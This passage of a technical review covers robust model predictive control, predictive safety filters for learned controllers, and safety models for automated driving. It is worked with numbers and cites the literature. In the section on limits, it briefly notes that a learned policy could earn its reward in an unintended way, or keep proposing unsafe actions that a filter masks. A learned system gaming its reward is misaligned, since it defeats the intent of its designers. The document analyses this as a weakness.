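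All these methods need calibration data that resemble the data in operation. This is hard to achieve for spacecraft cameras because accurately labelled images from orbit are scarce, so engineers calibrate on computer-generated ones. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) tests this calibration on real photographs of a spacecraft mock-up. A network locates 11 known points on the spacecraft and draws a disc around each. The method then keeps every pose (position and orientation) that places all 11 points inside their discs.

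The resulting set should contain the true pose in 90% of images. It did so in 80.4% under diffuse light and in 66.0% under a direct lamp. Some of the failures were detectable because no pose was consistent with all the discs. But 8.0% of the images under diffuse light and 18.1% under the lamp produced a plausible set that did not contain the true pose.

*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) reports a much worse result for another network on the same image collection. The network's nominal 90% regions contained the true orientation in only 21–27% of images under diffuse light and 9–13% under the lamp.

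Chenni and colleagues largely repaired their bounds by giving the synthetic calibration images the appearance of real photographs. Coverage rose to between 92% and 94%, and silent failures fell to about 3%. The discs' median radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111 in two example images. The method needs unlabelled real images from the same conditions. It still has no formal guarantee, because measuring the remaining mismatch would require labelled real images.

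Even a correct 90% bound on the sensing error is far too weak for tube MPC, because at ten images a second the error would exceed it once a second on average.

### A disturbance outside the set

If a gust exceeds its bound, the robust guarantee no longer applies. Input-to-state stability, the distance bound from the first section, can still limit the consequences. Olucak and Cunis (2026), in *Input-to-state Stable Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Realtime Feasibility*, give the standard definition, which in discrete time reads

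|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(largest |w| so far).

The function β fades to zero over time, and γ starts at zero and increases. For the balancing robot under u = −0.7x, the bound is

|x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x(0)| + 2 × largest |w|.

If the gusts reach 0.12 instead of 0.1, the long-run lean is at most 0.24 instead of 0.2. After a single gust of 0.3, the lean can reach 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.4. It is then at most 0.3, then 0.25, and so on. So a small excess causes a small additional deviation, which dies out once the gusts are back within the bound.

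This guarantee covers only the distance from the target, so a small excess can still break a constraint if the plan runs close to that constraint. For example, with a planned lean of 0.8, a gust of 0.15 can carry the robot to 1.05.

The guarantee also holds only in a limited region. The robot's formula assumes that the motor can deliver 0.7x, which is true up to a lean of about 1.43. At a lean of 5, full power only just stops the fall, even without gusts. Olucak and Cunis prove their result for states in a precomputed safe set and disturbances within the stated bound. To cover gusts outside W, a designer has to prove the guarantee for a larger set.

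Cai, Abdelghany and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Primal–Dual Certification of the Maximum Disturbance Radius in Robust MPC*, calculate how much protection is left after such an event. Their *reserve* is the largest factor by which the designer could scale W and still find a solution from the current state. Distance from a limit is a poor measure of this reserve because speed and braking power also matter. In their example of a moving cart, two states equally far from the position limit had reserves that differed by a factor of 36.

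### One in a million per step

Suppose each gust independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding its bound, and the controller runs at 10 steps per second. An hour has 36,000 steps, so the chance of at least one excess is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3.5%.

Over an eight-hour shift it is 25%. A guarantee for a single step can therefore sound stronger than it is. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) proves a single-step guarantee: with a chosen confidence, if the optimisation has a solution now, it will have one at the next step with at least a stated probability.

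The 3.5% is not the chance of an accident. If the planned lean is 0.5 and the robot is inside its tube, a single gust of up to 0.4 cannot push the lean past the limit. An excess can cause an accident only if it is large enough, in the wrong direction, and comes when the plan leaves little room before the limit. Even then, crossing the limit may be harmless if the limit itself includes a margin. Accidents can also happen without any excess, for example through a camera error.

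The risk also depends on whether the excesses are independent. If the same number came in runs of 100 steps, the chance of encountering a run in an hour would fall to about 0.04%. But each run would last ten seconds, and a steady push of 0.15 moves the robot's error to 0.3, well outside the tube.

To support the figure of one in a million with 95% confidence, an engineer would also have to record about three million independent gusts with none exceeding the bound, which would take more than 80 hours at this rate.

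### When the computer is late

A controller with a short average solution time can still miss deadlines. Iskender timed 18,000 optimisations for the spacecraft rendezvous. The slowest took more than 100 times as long as the median, and the slow cases occurred near the edge of the safety corridor, where the problem almost had no solution. These delays did not matter with 200 seconds between inputs, but a car's controller would have missed several deadlines.

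The optimisation may not be the main cause of delay. *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (2026) reports tests of a motorised mount that should receive a command every 10 milliseconds. The solver never took more than 2.8 milliseconds, yet 100 of 12,588 control cycles overran. Each cycle also included reading sensors, running a neural network and sending messages.

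Olucak and Cunis avoid most of the online computation. Before operation, they compute a safe set and a function that measures the distance from the target. The online optimisation then chooses only the current input, which must keep the state in the safe set under the worst disturbance. They compared this method with zoRo-RTI, an established robust method, on a simulated spacecraft that had to stop rotating.

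| Calculation | Typical time (ms) | Slowest time (ms) | Time between inputs (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iskender's tube MPC | 4.0 | 549 | 200,000 |
| Mount, solver alone | not given | 2.8 | 10 |
| Mount, whole cycle | not given | 44 | 10 |
| Olucak and Cunis | 0.015 | 0.064 | 100 |
| zoRo-RTI | 6.3 | 290 | 100 |

The results in the last two rows are for a three-state model on a desktop computer. The small controller's advantage is large enough that it would remain on a much slower processor, but the controller's precomputation has to find suitable polynomials, which gets harder as the number of states grows.

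### Stopping early with a usable plan

An interrupted solver may return a plan that violates the constraints. Some methods avoid this by starting from the shifted previous plan, which is already feasible, and keeping it feasible while improving it. *Practical Considerations for Implementing Robust-to-Early Termination Model Predictive Control* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) studies a method of this type for systems without disturbances. The method adds a barrier term to the cost to push the plan away from every limit, then follows the slope of this modified cost downhill. In theory, the computer can stop at any moment and apply the current plan.

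The original proof assumes that the plan changes continuously, but a computer updates it in steps, and a step can cross the barrier. In 1,000 simulated drone flights, three fixed step sizes led to violations in 100%, 85.2% and 48.9% of cases. An extremely small step caused none, but it hardly improves the plan in the time available. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh derive a step size that adapts to the distance from the nearest limit. They prove that it keeps the plan feasible, and it caused no violations in the simulations.

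Other guarantees allow for an optimisation that stops before it finishes. In *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026), stopping early leaves a mismatch between the plan and the nonlinear model. The bound on this mismatch shrinks by a fixed factor with each iteration, and the designer can tighten the constraints by the size of the bound.

Cai and colleagues calculate the reserve in stages. Repairing the old plan gives a lower bound, and information from the previous optimisation gives an upper bound. Each further stage can only bring the bounds closer together, so the computer can stop after any stage once it also has a usable plan. For a car model with a horizon of 40 steps, the median time was 2.0 milliseconds, compared with 4.3 for solving the full problems. The method was slower in difficult cases, with a 95th percentile of 10.5 milliseconds compared with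 5.4, so it reduces the typical computation time but not the worst delays.

### When there is no solution

If the robot is at a lean of 1.05, no plan can satisfy |x| ≤ 1 at the first step. A soft limit replaces the constraint with

|x| ≤ 1 + s, with s ≥ 0,

and adds a penalty on the *slack variable* s to the cost. The optimiser then accepts s = 0.05 for the first step and plans the way back.

The form of the penalty for exceeding a limit affects whether the solution stays within it. Suppose the task is to minimise (x − 2)² with x ≤ 1, and let s be the amount by which x exceeds 1. At the limit, increasing x reduces the cost at a rate of 2. A penalty of ρs with ρ above 2 outweighs this reduction, so the solution is exactly x = 1. A penalty of ρs² is close to zero for small violations, so the solution always exceeds the limit. Even with ρ = 99, the solution is x = 1.01.

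In tube MPC, the designer can soften the tightened limits, so that the plan may exceed them at a penalty. If the plan reaches a lean of 0.85 when the tightened limit is 0.8, the actual lean may still stay within the real limit, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Motor limits stay hard because the motor cannot physically exceed them.

The controller can also go back to its last feasible plan, as in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026). Whether this is safe depends on the cause of the failure. If the solver was only late and all disturbances lie in W, the old plan remains safe to the end of the horizon, provided its tube feedback keeps using new measurements. The terminal controller can then take over. If a gust outside W caused the failure, the real state may have left the tube, in which case the safety proof no longer applies. If an obstacle has moved,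 the old plan may lead into it, so a road vehicle needs a separate fallback manoeuvre.

If a fallback requires its own optimisation, that optimisation can also finish too late. Lunardi and colleagues timed the calculation of a safe stop for their robot arm in 423 simulated cases. The calculation took 1.7 milliseconds on average but exceeded the 5-millisecond control step in one case.

### Unmet premises and what the controller can notice

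A theorem is false if some case meets all its premises and contradicts its conclusion, so a broken limit alone does not disprove it. One false claim, discussed in the section on tubes, is that a plan with constant tightened limits can always start at the measured state. The only remedy is to change the design or weaken the claim.

The first theorem on early stopping was true, but it assumed that calculation is continuous, which is not the case on a computer. Olucak and Cunis point out a similar gap in their own method. Their proof assumes the input can change continuously, but the controller holds it constant between samples. They saw no violation in simulation, but the theorem does not rule one out.

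A controller can detect some unmet premises while it runs.

| Failure | Possible sign | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | solver's status report | at once |
| Late solver | timer | at the deadline |
| Interrupted solver returns a bad plan | check of the plan against every constraint | before the input is applied |
| Disturbance outside W | measured state outside its predicted set | one step later, if the measurement is accurate |
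| Sensor error outside its bound | no possible pose left, or two sensors disagree | possibly never |

Sensor errors are the hardest to notice because the controller uses the same sensor to check for errors. Suppose the balancing robot's plan is to hold a lean of 0.4, and its tilt sensor drifts slowly until it reads 0.5 too low. The controller treats the readings as exact, so the robot ends up at a lean of 1.1, past its limit, while the sensor shows 0.6. A perfect sensor would show the same 0.6 under a steady gust of 0.1, which lies in W. The measured state therefore stays in the tube, and the solver reports success at every step. The robot needs a second source of information about its lean to detect the error.

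## Predictive safety filters for learned controllers

A neural network can learn by trial and error to drive a wheeled loader or swing up a pendulum, but usually nobody can prove that it will never issue a dangerous command. Robust MPC can add a safety guarantee while leaving the task to the network. It acts as a *safety filter*, a component that passes another controller's command when it is provably safe and otherwise changes it. At every step, the network proposes an input, and the predictive controller checks whether the system can still be kept safe after applying it.

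Didier (2025) explains in *Safety, Stability and Performance in Learning-Based Control Using Predictive Control Methods* that MPC alone can struggle with tasks whose cost function rarely reflects progress, because they need a long prediction horizon. Learned controllers can handle such tasks better. Reiter and colleagues classify the ways of combining MPC with reinforcement learning by the role of MPC, which can be an expert that the network imitates during training, part of the policy that acts on the system, or a way to estimate the value of a state. A network that merely imitates an MPC expert does not inherit the expert's proof, because the imitation is never exact. A safety filter preserves the proof because it keeps solving the optimisation problem during operation.

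### The algorithm

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, present a predictive safety filter for nonlinear systems with an uncertain model. They count safe reinforcement learning under physical limits among the main open problems in AI safety. At every step, the filter does the following:

1. Measure the state x and receive the proposed input u_L.
2. Find planned inputs v(0), …, v(N−1) that minimise the distance between v(0) and u_L. The plan starts at x, follows the nominal model, respects limits that tighten along the horizon, and ends in a tightened terminal set.
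3. If a solution exists, apply v(0) and keep the rest as a backup plan.
4. If no solution exists, solve the problem again with a shorter horizon, equal to what remains of the last full-length plan, and apply the first input.
5. If nothing remains of that plan, the state is in the terminal set. Apply the terminal controller until step 2 has a solution again.

For the balancing robot, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, the growing margins from the section on tubes require a planned next lean of at most 0.9. Suppose the lean is 0.8. If the network proposes −0.3, the planned next lean is 0.66 and the filter passes the proposal unchanged. If it proposes +0.5, the planned next lean would be 1.46, so the filter instead applies −0.06, the closest input that keeps the planned lean within 0.9. The real lean then ends up between 0.8 and 1.

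### Why the proposal cannot break the guarantee

The following proof shows that the system respects its limits forever if every disturbance lies in W and step 2 has a solution at time 0.

1. Whenever step 2 has a solution, the current state and the applied input respect the limits, because they are the first entries of the plan.
2. The next state differs from the planned one by some w in W. As in the earlier proof for growing margins, the old plan without its first step, corrected by feedback, still respects the tightened limits. This candidate has N−1 steps and ends in the terminal set.
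3. At the next time, the filter therefore finds either a new plan of full length or one with N−1 steps. Both supply an input within the limits.
4. If the full-length problem keeps failing, the same argument gives plans of N−2 steps, N−3 steps and so on. After N failures the state is in the terminal set, where the terminal controller keeps the system within its limits from then on.

The proposal u_L appears only in the objective, and the proof uses only the constraints. The proof therefore holds whether u_L comes from a badly trained network, a network that is still learning, or a human with a joystick.

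Unlike in ordinary MPC, the terminal set here does not have to be invariant. Wabersich and Zeilinger's example is a pendulum whose terminal set contains all states within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and slower than 30 degrees per second. With the motor off, a pendulum released at 30 degrees swings through the bottom much faster than this speed limit and leaves the set, but it stays well inside the angle limits. The shifted plan then cannot be validly extended by one more step, so the algorithm needs shorter horizons.

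Wabersich and Zeilinger learn the model from data, so their error bound holds only with some probability p. Because p is the probability that the bound holds jointly at all times, the system also respects its limits at all times with probability at least p. A designer still has to obtain such a bound. For the pendulum, Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the margins by random simulation instead of deriving them from the theorem. With their settings, the limits at the end of the 20-step plan are 38% tighter than the real ones.

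The simulated pendulum had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. Its motor was too weak to lift it directly, and the model was trained on data from near the bottom. The pendulum succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of operation in all, with no violations. The filter intervened less as the model improved. The same learning policy broke the limits when it ran without the filter.

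### Safe, but stuck or slightly outside

Suppose the network always proposes full power to the right. Near the limit, the filter changes this to u = 0.9 − 1.2x, one of the four control laws in the first section. The robot stays safe, but it leans between 0.8 and 1 forever and does nothing useful. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) add conditions from MPC theory that also make the filtered system converge, and demonstrate them on a driver-assistance problem.

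A second weakness is that the real system can leave the region where the filter has a plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can cause this. They add an optimisation with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the state back to where the original filter works. Didier extends this recovery method to systems with disturbances.

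### Other ways to build a filter

The ideal filter intervenes as little as possible. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe it using the *largest safe set*, the set of all states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. This set is usually smaller than the set of permitted states. For example, a drone heading for a wall too fast to stop has not crashed yet, but it is already outside the safe set. The ideal filter changes an input only if that input could take the system out of the largest safe set. For the balancing robot, this set is the whole permitted range, and the ideal filter is the same as the predictive one above. In general the two filters differ, because a finite plan with tightened limits misses some safe options.

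*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the largest safe set directly. Like dynamic programming, it works backwards in time, finding for each state the smallest safety margin that will occur under the best control and the worst disturbance. States with a positive margin are safe. The usual method stores these margins on a grid, which becomes too large for systems with more than a few state variables.

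A *control barrier function* h avoids the grid. It is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge, and at every safe state some permitted input must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is zero at zero and increases with h. The state may approach the edge, but ever more slowly. At each moment the filter solves a small quadratic program for the closest input that meets this condition. The hard part is finding h. For a cart at distance d from a wall, h = d does not work, because it ignores the cart's speed v. With maximum braking a, a suitable choice is h = 2ad − v², which is positive exactly when the cart can still stop. Few machines have such a simple formula, and Bajelani and van Heusden (2024) point out that limits on the inputs make the search harder.

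*Backup-policy filters* use a backup controller that the designer already trusts, such as one that brakes or drives to a refuge. They simulate running the proposed controller for a while and then switching to this backup controller. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a terminal set, they let the proposed controller act.

The table shows what each filter does when the robot leans by 0.8 and the network proposes +0.5. The barrier function, h = 1 − |x|, may lose at most half its value per step, and the backup controller is u = −0.7x.

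| Filter | Computed offline | Computed online | Input applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi | largest safe set, on a grid | comparison with stored values | −0.06 |
| Barrier function | h | small quadratic program | −0.16 |
| Backup policy | backup controller and terminal set | one or more simulations | −0.56 |
| Predictive | margins and terminal set | optimisation over N steps | −0.06 |

The barrier function also intervenes earlier than the others. When the robot is upright, the function caps the input at 0.4, although 0.9 would still be safe. This cap makes the robot approach its limit gradually. The backup-policy filter makes the largest correction because it replaces a rejected input completely.

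The choice of safe set can matter more than the type of filter. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues first try the simplest design on an inverted pendulum. A stabilising controller takes over when the state reaches the edge of a precomputed ellipse. According to the published matrix, this ellipse covers only 17% of the permitted states. Even an ideal filter could use only about half of the permitted states, because the motor cannot hold the pendulum against gravity beyond a lean of 0.15 radians. Switching between controllers also makes the input jump back and forth.

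### Judging a controller by its backup

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that rely on a backup controller. Model predictive shielding lets the proposed controller act for one step only if the backup could safely take over immediately afterwards. Gatekeeper tries many times for switching to the backup and accepts the proposal if any of them works. Backup CBF builds a barrier function from the simulated backup manoeuvre and corrects the input with a quadratic program.

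In one simulation, a robot must get through a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. Its backup is to hide in a side pocket. In the other, a car on a five-lane road has a clear lane ahead, and its backup is to change to an empty lane. Each result is an average over five random starts.

| Filter | Corridor: proposals passed | Goal reached | Time (ms) | Road: proposals passed | Time (ms) |
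|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | no | 10.3 | 60.8% | 27.9 |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 | 67.5% | 2.6 |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 | 100% | 3.6 |

With the first two filters, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never got through, because both test only whether the backup manoeuvre is feasible now or one step from now. Driving on can be safe even when turning back is not, because the robot will reach the goal before the obstacle returns. Gatekeeper can find this option, and running its simulations in parallel cuts its computation time in the corridor to 1.3 milliseconds. Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper passes the proposal in every state where shielding does.

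The extra freedom depends on a longer forecast. In the corridor, gatekeeper forecasts up to 22 seconds ahead, including the backup manoeuvre. The simulated obstacle moves exactly as predicted, which a forklift with a human driver might not do.

A predictive filter also recomputes its backup plan at every step, so it does not depend on one fixed manoeuvre. It needs an optimiser that finishes in time and a model simple enough to optimise over.

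### A 23-tonne loader

The model that a predictive safety filter needs can be hard to get. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (Roullier, Chevet and colleagues, 2026) describes a Caterpillar loader with no sensors for its current gear or hydraulic pressures. One network, trained in a simulator learned from data, acts 100 times a second to make the loader follow speed commands. The loader and this network together respond much like a simple second-order system, which the filter can predict with little computation. A second network proposes speed and steering commands four times a second, and the filter checks those.

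The backup plan must end in a state from which the loader can stop before any obstacle. By the published formula, the loader needs 3.3 metres to stop from a speed of 2 metres per second, plus an allowance for the movement of its central joint. A further margin covers the largest difference between prediction and measurement in the recorded runs. The safety theorem holds as long as future differences are no larger, which the recordings make plausible but cannot prove.

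Roullier and colleagues tested three objectives for the filter on one long simulated route with several obstacles. The first penalises changes to the network's next command only, as in the original algorithm. The second penalises changes to all the network's commands over the plan, which the filter predicts by running the network on the simple model. The third also penalises deviations from the path the network would have taken.

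| Objective | Mean change to speed command (m/s) | Mean change to steering command (rad) | Smallest clearance (m) | Mean tracking error (m) | Time to finish (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next command | 1.304 | 0.027 | 0.17 | 1.65 until stuck | never finished |
| All commands | 0.010 | 0.072 | 1.59 | 3.60 | 177 |
| Commands and path | 0.022 | 0.082 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 137 |

No version hit an obstacle, but the filter designed to make the smallest change at each step changed the speed command by far the most overall. It let the loader drive up to the first obstacle, where its commands switched back and forth without getting the loader around it. A filter that minimises the total change over all time would avoid this, but it would require every future proposal in advance. Predicting the network's proposals for the next few seconds is a workable substitute.

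The third version also ran on the real machine for one production cycle. The reference path passed 0.75 metres from a wall, and the loader is 3 metres wide, so following the path exactly would have caused a collision. The filter kept the side of the machine about half a metre from the wall and then returned it to the path. Commands arrived every 0.28 seconds on average instead of the planned 0.25, with one delay of 0.59 seconds as the loader crept to its final position. The system worked on a real building site, but one cycle gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

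### Filters with weaker guarantees

Several recent filters give up part of the safety proof to handle systems that are harder to model or analyse. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulate a library of fallback manoeuvres in parallel and pick one that leaves the widest choice of inputs. They tested it on a quadrotor among virtual obstacles and a small rover among pedestrians. The fallbacks need not end in a terminal set, so in general the method certifies safety only for the length of the simulation. It guarantees safety beyond that if every manoeuvre is a proper backup policy.

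*Shield-Loco* (2026) puts a predictive filter around a learned walking controller for legged robots. The filter simulates the robot's next footholds together with the controller. If it predicts a violation, it searches for better footholds by sampling, with an objective that balances safety against task reward.

Learning can also replace the Hamilton–Jacobi grid. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) trains such a filter mainly on trajectories along the edge of the safe set, where mistakes matter most. In a test, a human driver tried to race a real car around an oval track. Near the edge, the filter corrected the steering angle at the wheels by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) and slowed the car before a turn. In one recorded turn that the driver would have missed, it kept the car on the track.

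### Learning with the filter switched on

With an ideal filter, the learning algorithm can ignore safety. Hsu and colleagues show that the best policy for the filtered system performs as well as the best safe policy for the original one. Real filters are approximations. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a neural network trained in a simulator replaces the ideal filter for a simulated car. The network has no formal guarantee, but it made safety violations during training much rarer.

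Training the policy with the filter in place helps. *FAITH* (2026), which learns a filter and a task policy together, reports that a policy trained without the filter did not adapt to its corrections and performed its task less well. A new policy trained through the finished filter with a standard learning algorithm had safety rates of 99.98% and 100% in two test environments.

Such figures describe the policy and filter together. A policy can constantly propose unsafe actions and still show zero violations because the filter corrects each one, which *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) calls the filter-masking problem. For example, the network that always pushes the balancing robot to the right has zero violations with the filter on. If a wrong model or a late solver disables the filter, nothing else protects the robot. The paper therefore reports violations before and after filtering and adds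 a test with the protection switched off. A falling number of interventions, as in the pendulum example, is also evidence of a better policy, though it can also result from a better model.

### Limits that someone has to write down

A filter can only enforce limits that someone has written as a set of permitted states. If the second network drove safely to the wrong stockpile, the loader's filter would pass its commands unchanged, as its specification requires. It would do the same for a network that earned its reward in an unintended way while staying within the limits.

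Sets of states can express more than limits on position and speed. Hsu and colleagues include the robot's surroundings in the state, so a limit can refer to an obstacle or another vehicle. A rule about the past also becomes a set of states if the designer adds a memory variable. For example, a rule that a motor may spend no more than three minutes above 80 degrees becomes a limit on a timer that runs while the motor is above that temperature. Limits can also change during operation. A predictive filter includes the current obstacles in its optimisation at every step, whereas a barrier function for one safe set generally has to be replaced when the set changes.

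Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee only states conditions under which a specified class of failures will not occur. Engineers of automated cars call these conditions the *operational design domain*, which may specify the type of road, the weather or the time of day. This definition answers another criticism, that guarantees promise "absolute safety", which no machine can deliver. It also means that other safeguards have to address failures outside the specified class.

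*Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes applying safety filters to the internal representations of generative AI systems, to cover harms that are hard to specify in physical terms. In its hypothetical example, an AI system is about to tell a person to heat food in a bowl, and the filter changes "bowl" to "microwave-safe bowl". An engineer can measure a loader's distance to a wall and compare its predicted and actual stopping distances, but a filter for conversations would have to learn from data both which outcomes are harmful and how to predict what the person will do. Errors in either could let through a harmful sentence that violates none of the limits the filter checks.

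## Autonomous vehicles and the behaviour of other road users

An engineer can measure how far a loader's braking distance deviates from its model and add the largest deviation to the safety margin, but cannot measure in the same way what the driver in the next lane will do. A safety proof for a road vehicle therefore needs two uncertainty sets. One covers errors in the car's own motion, from sources such as wind, tyre grip and imperfect path tracking. The other consists of assumptions about how other road users behave.

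### A tube around the car's own path

Suppose wind, a sloping road surface and errors in the steering model together push a car sideways at up to 0.5 m/s². The tracking controller responds with a sideways acceleration of

−2e − 2.83ė,

where e is the offset from the planned path and ė its rate of change. If the car starts on its path, the offset never exceeds 0.5/2 = 0.25 metres, which is what a steady side wind would cause. The corrections never need more than 0.64 m/s². In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so the plan may stray up to 0.55 metres from the centre.

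On a dry road, where the tyres can provide about 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the reserve for corrections hardly matters. On ice they may provide only 1 m/s², and the reserve takes up most of that. On an icy curve with a 300-metre radius, the reserve lowers the permitted speed from 17 to about 10 m/s.

Overestimating tyre grip does more harm than a gust because it makes the assumed input limits too generous. At 20 metres per second, the same curve requires a lateral acceleration of 1.33 m/s², so on ice the car leaves its lane regardless of the feedback. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles*, a 2026 review, lists controllers that adapt to tyre friction and a tube controller for steering. *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites other tube designs for semi-autonomous cars, path tracking and off-road robots.

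Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, computed all the space that the automated car might occupy, given sensor noise, disturbances and a partly unknown starting state, and all the space that other road users might occupy. The car's plan is safe if the two spaces never overlap. They demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. How restrictive the method is depends largely on which behaviours of other drivers the calculation includes.

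### The gap to the car in front

At one extreme, a planner could assume that other drivers might do anything their cars physically can. According to *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), a car in dense traffic that planned for every other driver trying to hit it would predict a collision every few seconds. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if the drivers around it ram it, and it can avoid such situations only by staying parked.

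*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the legal duty to take reasonable care. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas, the first of which is not to hit someone from behind.

The required gap follows from a simple worst case. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car may still accelerate during its reaction time ρ, and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. With speeds v_r and v_f for the rear and front car, the gap must be at least

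d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here a is the rear car's largest acceleration during the reaction time, b its guaranteed braking, and B the hardest braking assumed for the front car.

Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres while reacting and 120.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 56.25 metres while braking. The gap must therefore be at least 79.1 metres. The table shows how the gap depends on B, and how many 5-metre cars a lane could carry at each spacing.

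| Hardest braking assumed for the front car (m/s²) | Required gap (m) | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane and hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.9 | 0.8 | 3,870 |
| 6 | 60.4 | 2.0 | 1,650 |
| 8 | 79.1 | 2.6 | 1,280 |
| no limit | 135.4 | 4.5 | 770 |

The last row treats the front car as if it could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because it would prevent normal traffic flow.

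If the rear car keeps a gap of 60.4 metres and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² after all, the proof no longer applies. In the worst case, the rear car hits the stationary front car at 12 m/s. It could still avoid the collision by braking at 4.7 m/s² or more, which most cars can do on a dry road. The guaranteed value b also has to hold in the rain and with worn tyres, so the car can often brake harder than b.

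The proof that a car following the rule never hits the car in front works by induction:

1. The car starts with a safe gap.
2. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b or more, for as long as the gap remains unsafe.
3. The gap was safe until just before that moment, so by the formula the cars cannot collide before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped.
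4. A stopped car does not start until the gap is safe. The argument then repeats from step 1.

Each neighbouring car sets an upper limit on the autonomous car's acceleration, and the autonomous car obeys the lowest limit. This works because no rule requires it to accelerate. If it also had to speed up for a tailgater, the rules could contradict each other, and the planner would have to consider all the cars together. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models the distance rules formally and states safety theorems for cars driving in the same and in opposite directions.

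### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set values such as B, because they determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others. IEEE Standard 2846, published in April 2022, is a step towards this. For a set of traffic scenarios, it defines the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers of safety models have to consider. The introductory slides in IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrate the idea with the question of whether a driver would really consider that someone could suddenly jump sideways into the road, or would rely on experience.

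The standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction. IEEE's working group on the behavioral safety of automated driving systems, which wrote it, says that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. Its assumptions concern only motion, such as speed and acceleration, and *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that regulators or manufacturers still have to refine them. For example, it is still undecided how they should change with the type of road a car is designed for.

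IEEE's separate *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* covers ways to find suitable values for a given scenario and road. One source is recorded traffic, from which *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives bounds for four scenarios, with each bound tied to a measurable rate of occurrence. Such a bound serves as a hard limit in the proof, but some drivers will exceed it.

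Two cars can also be unsafe together even if each follows the standard. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that the standard neither prescribes how the automated car itself must behave nor includes a procedure for assessing conformity. Suppose one manufacturer's cars brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency, while another's keep a gap that assumes the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s². Each design may be sound under its own assumptions, but the second car can run into the first.

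Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Model Predictive Control with Adjustable Uncertainty Sets*, present a planner for cars that communicate. It chooses the size of the uncertainty set together with the inputs, and tries to keep the gap small while tolerating as much deviation as possible from the other cars' predicted motion. In the example above, a gap of 60.4 metres tolerates braking of up to 6 m/s², and an extra 19 metres raises that limit to 8 m/s². The terminal set contains pairs of a state and an uncertainty set, so the controller can keep tolerating a suitable set of deviations after the plan ends.

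### Cruise control with held inputs

Robust MPC can enforce a following distance directly, treating the front car's acceleration as the disturbance. Schutz, Vallon and Borrelli do this in *Safe Adaptive-Sampling Control via Robust M-Step Hold Model Predictive Control*, where the controller may hold its input constant for several steps to save computation. The model uses 0.1-second steps. The gap must stay between 5 and 100 m and the speed between 0 and 40 m/s, and both cars can accelerate or brake at up to 4 m/s².

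During a hold the controller cannot react, so uncertainty builds up. The front car's speed may differ from the prediction by 0.4 metres per second after 0.1 seconds and by 4 metres per second after one second, when the gap may also be off by 2 metres. The controller tightens the limits by this growing amount and requires the state at the end of each hold to lie in a precomputed safe set. Finding that set requires considering only a front car that brakes fully until it stops and one that accelerates fully to top speed. The top speed is necessary because a following car could not stay within 100 metres of a car that accelerated forever.

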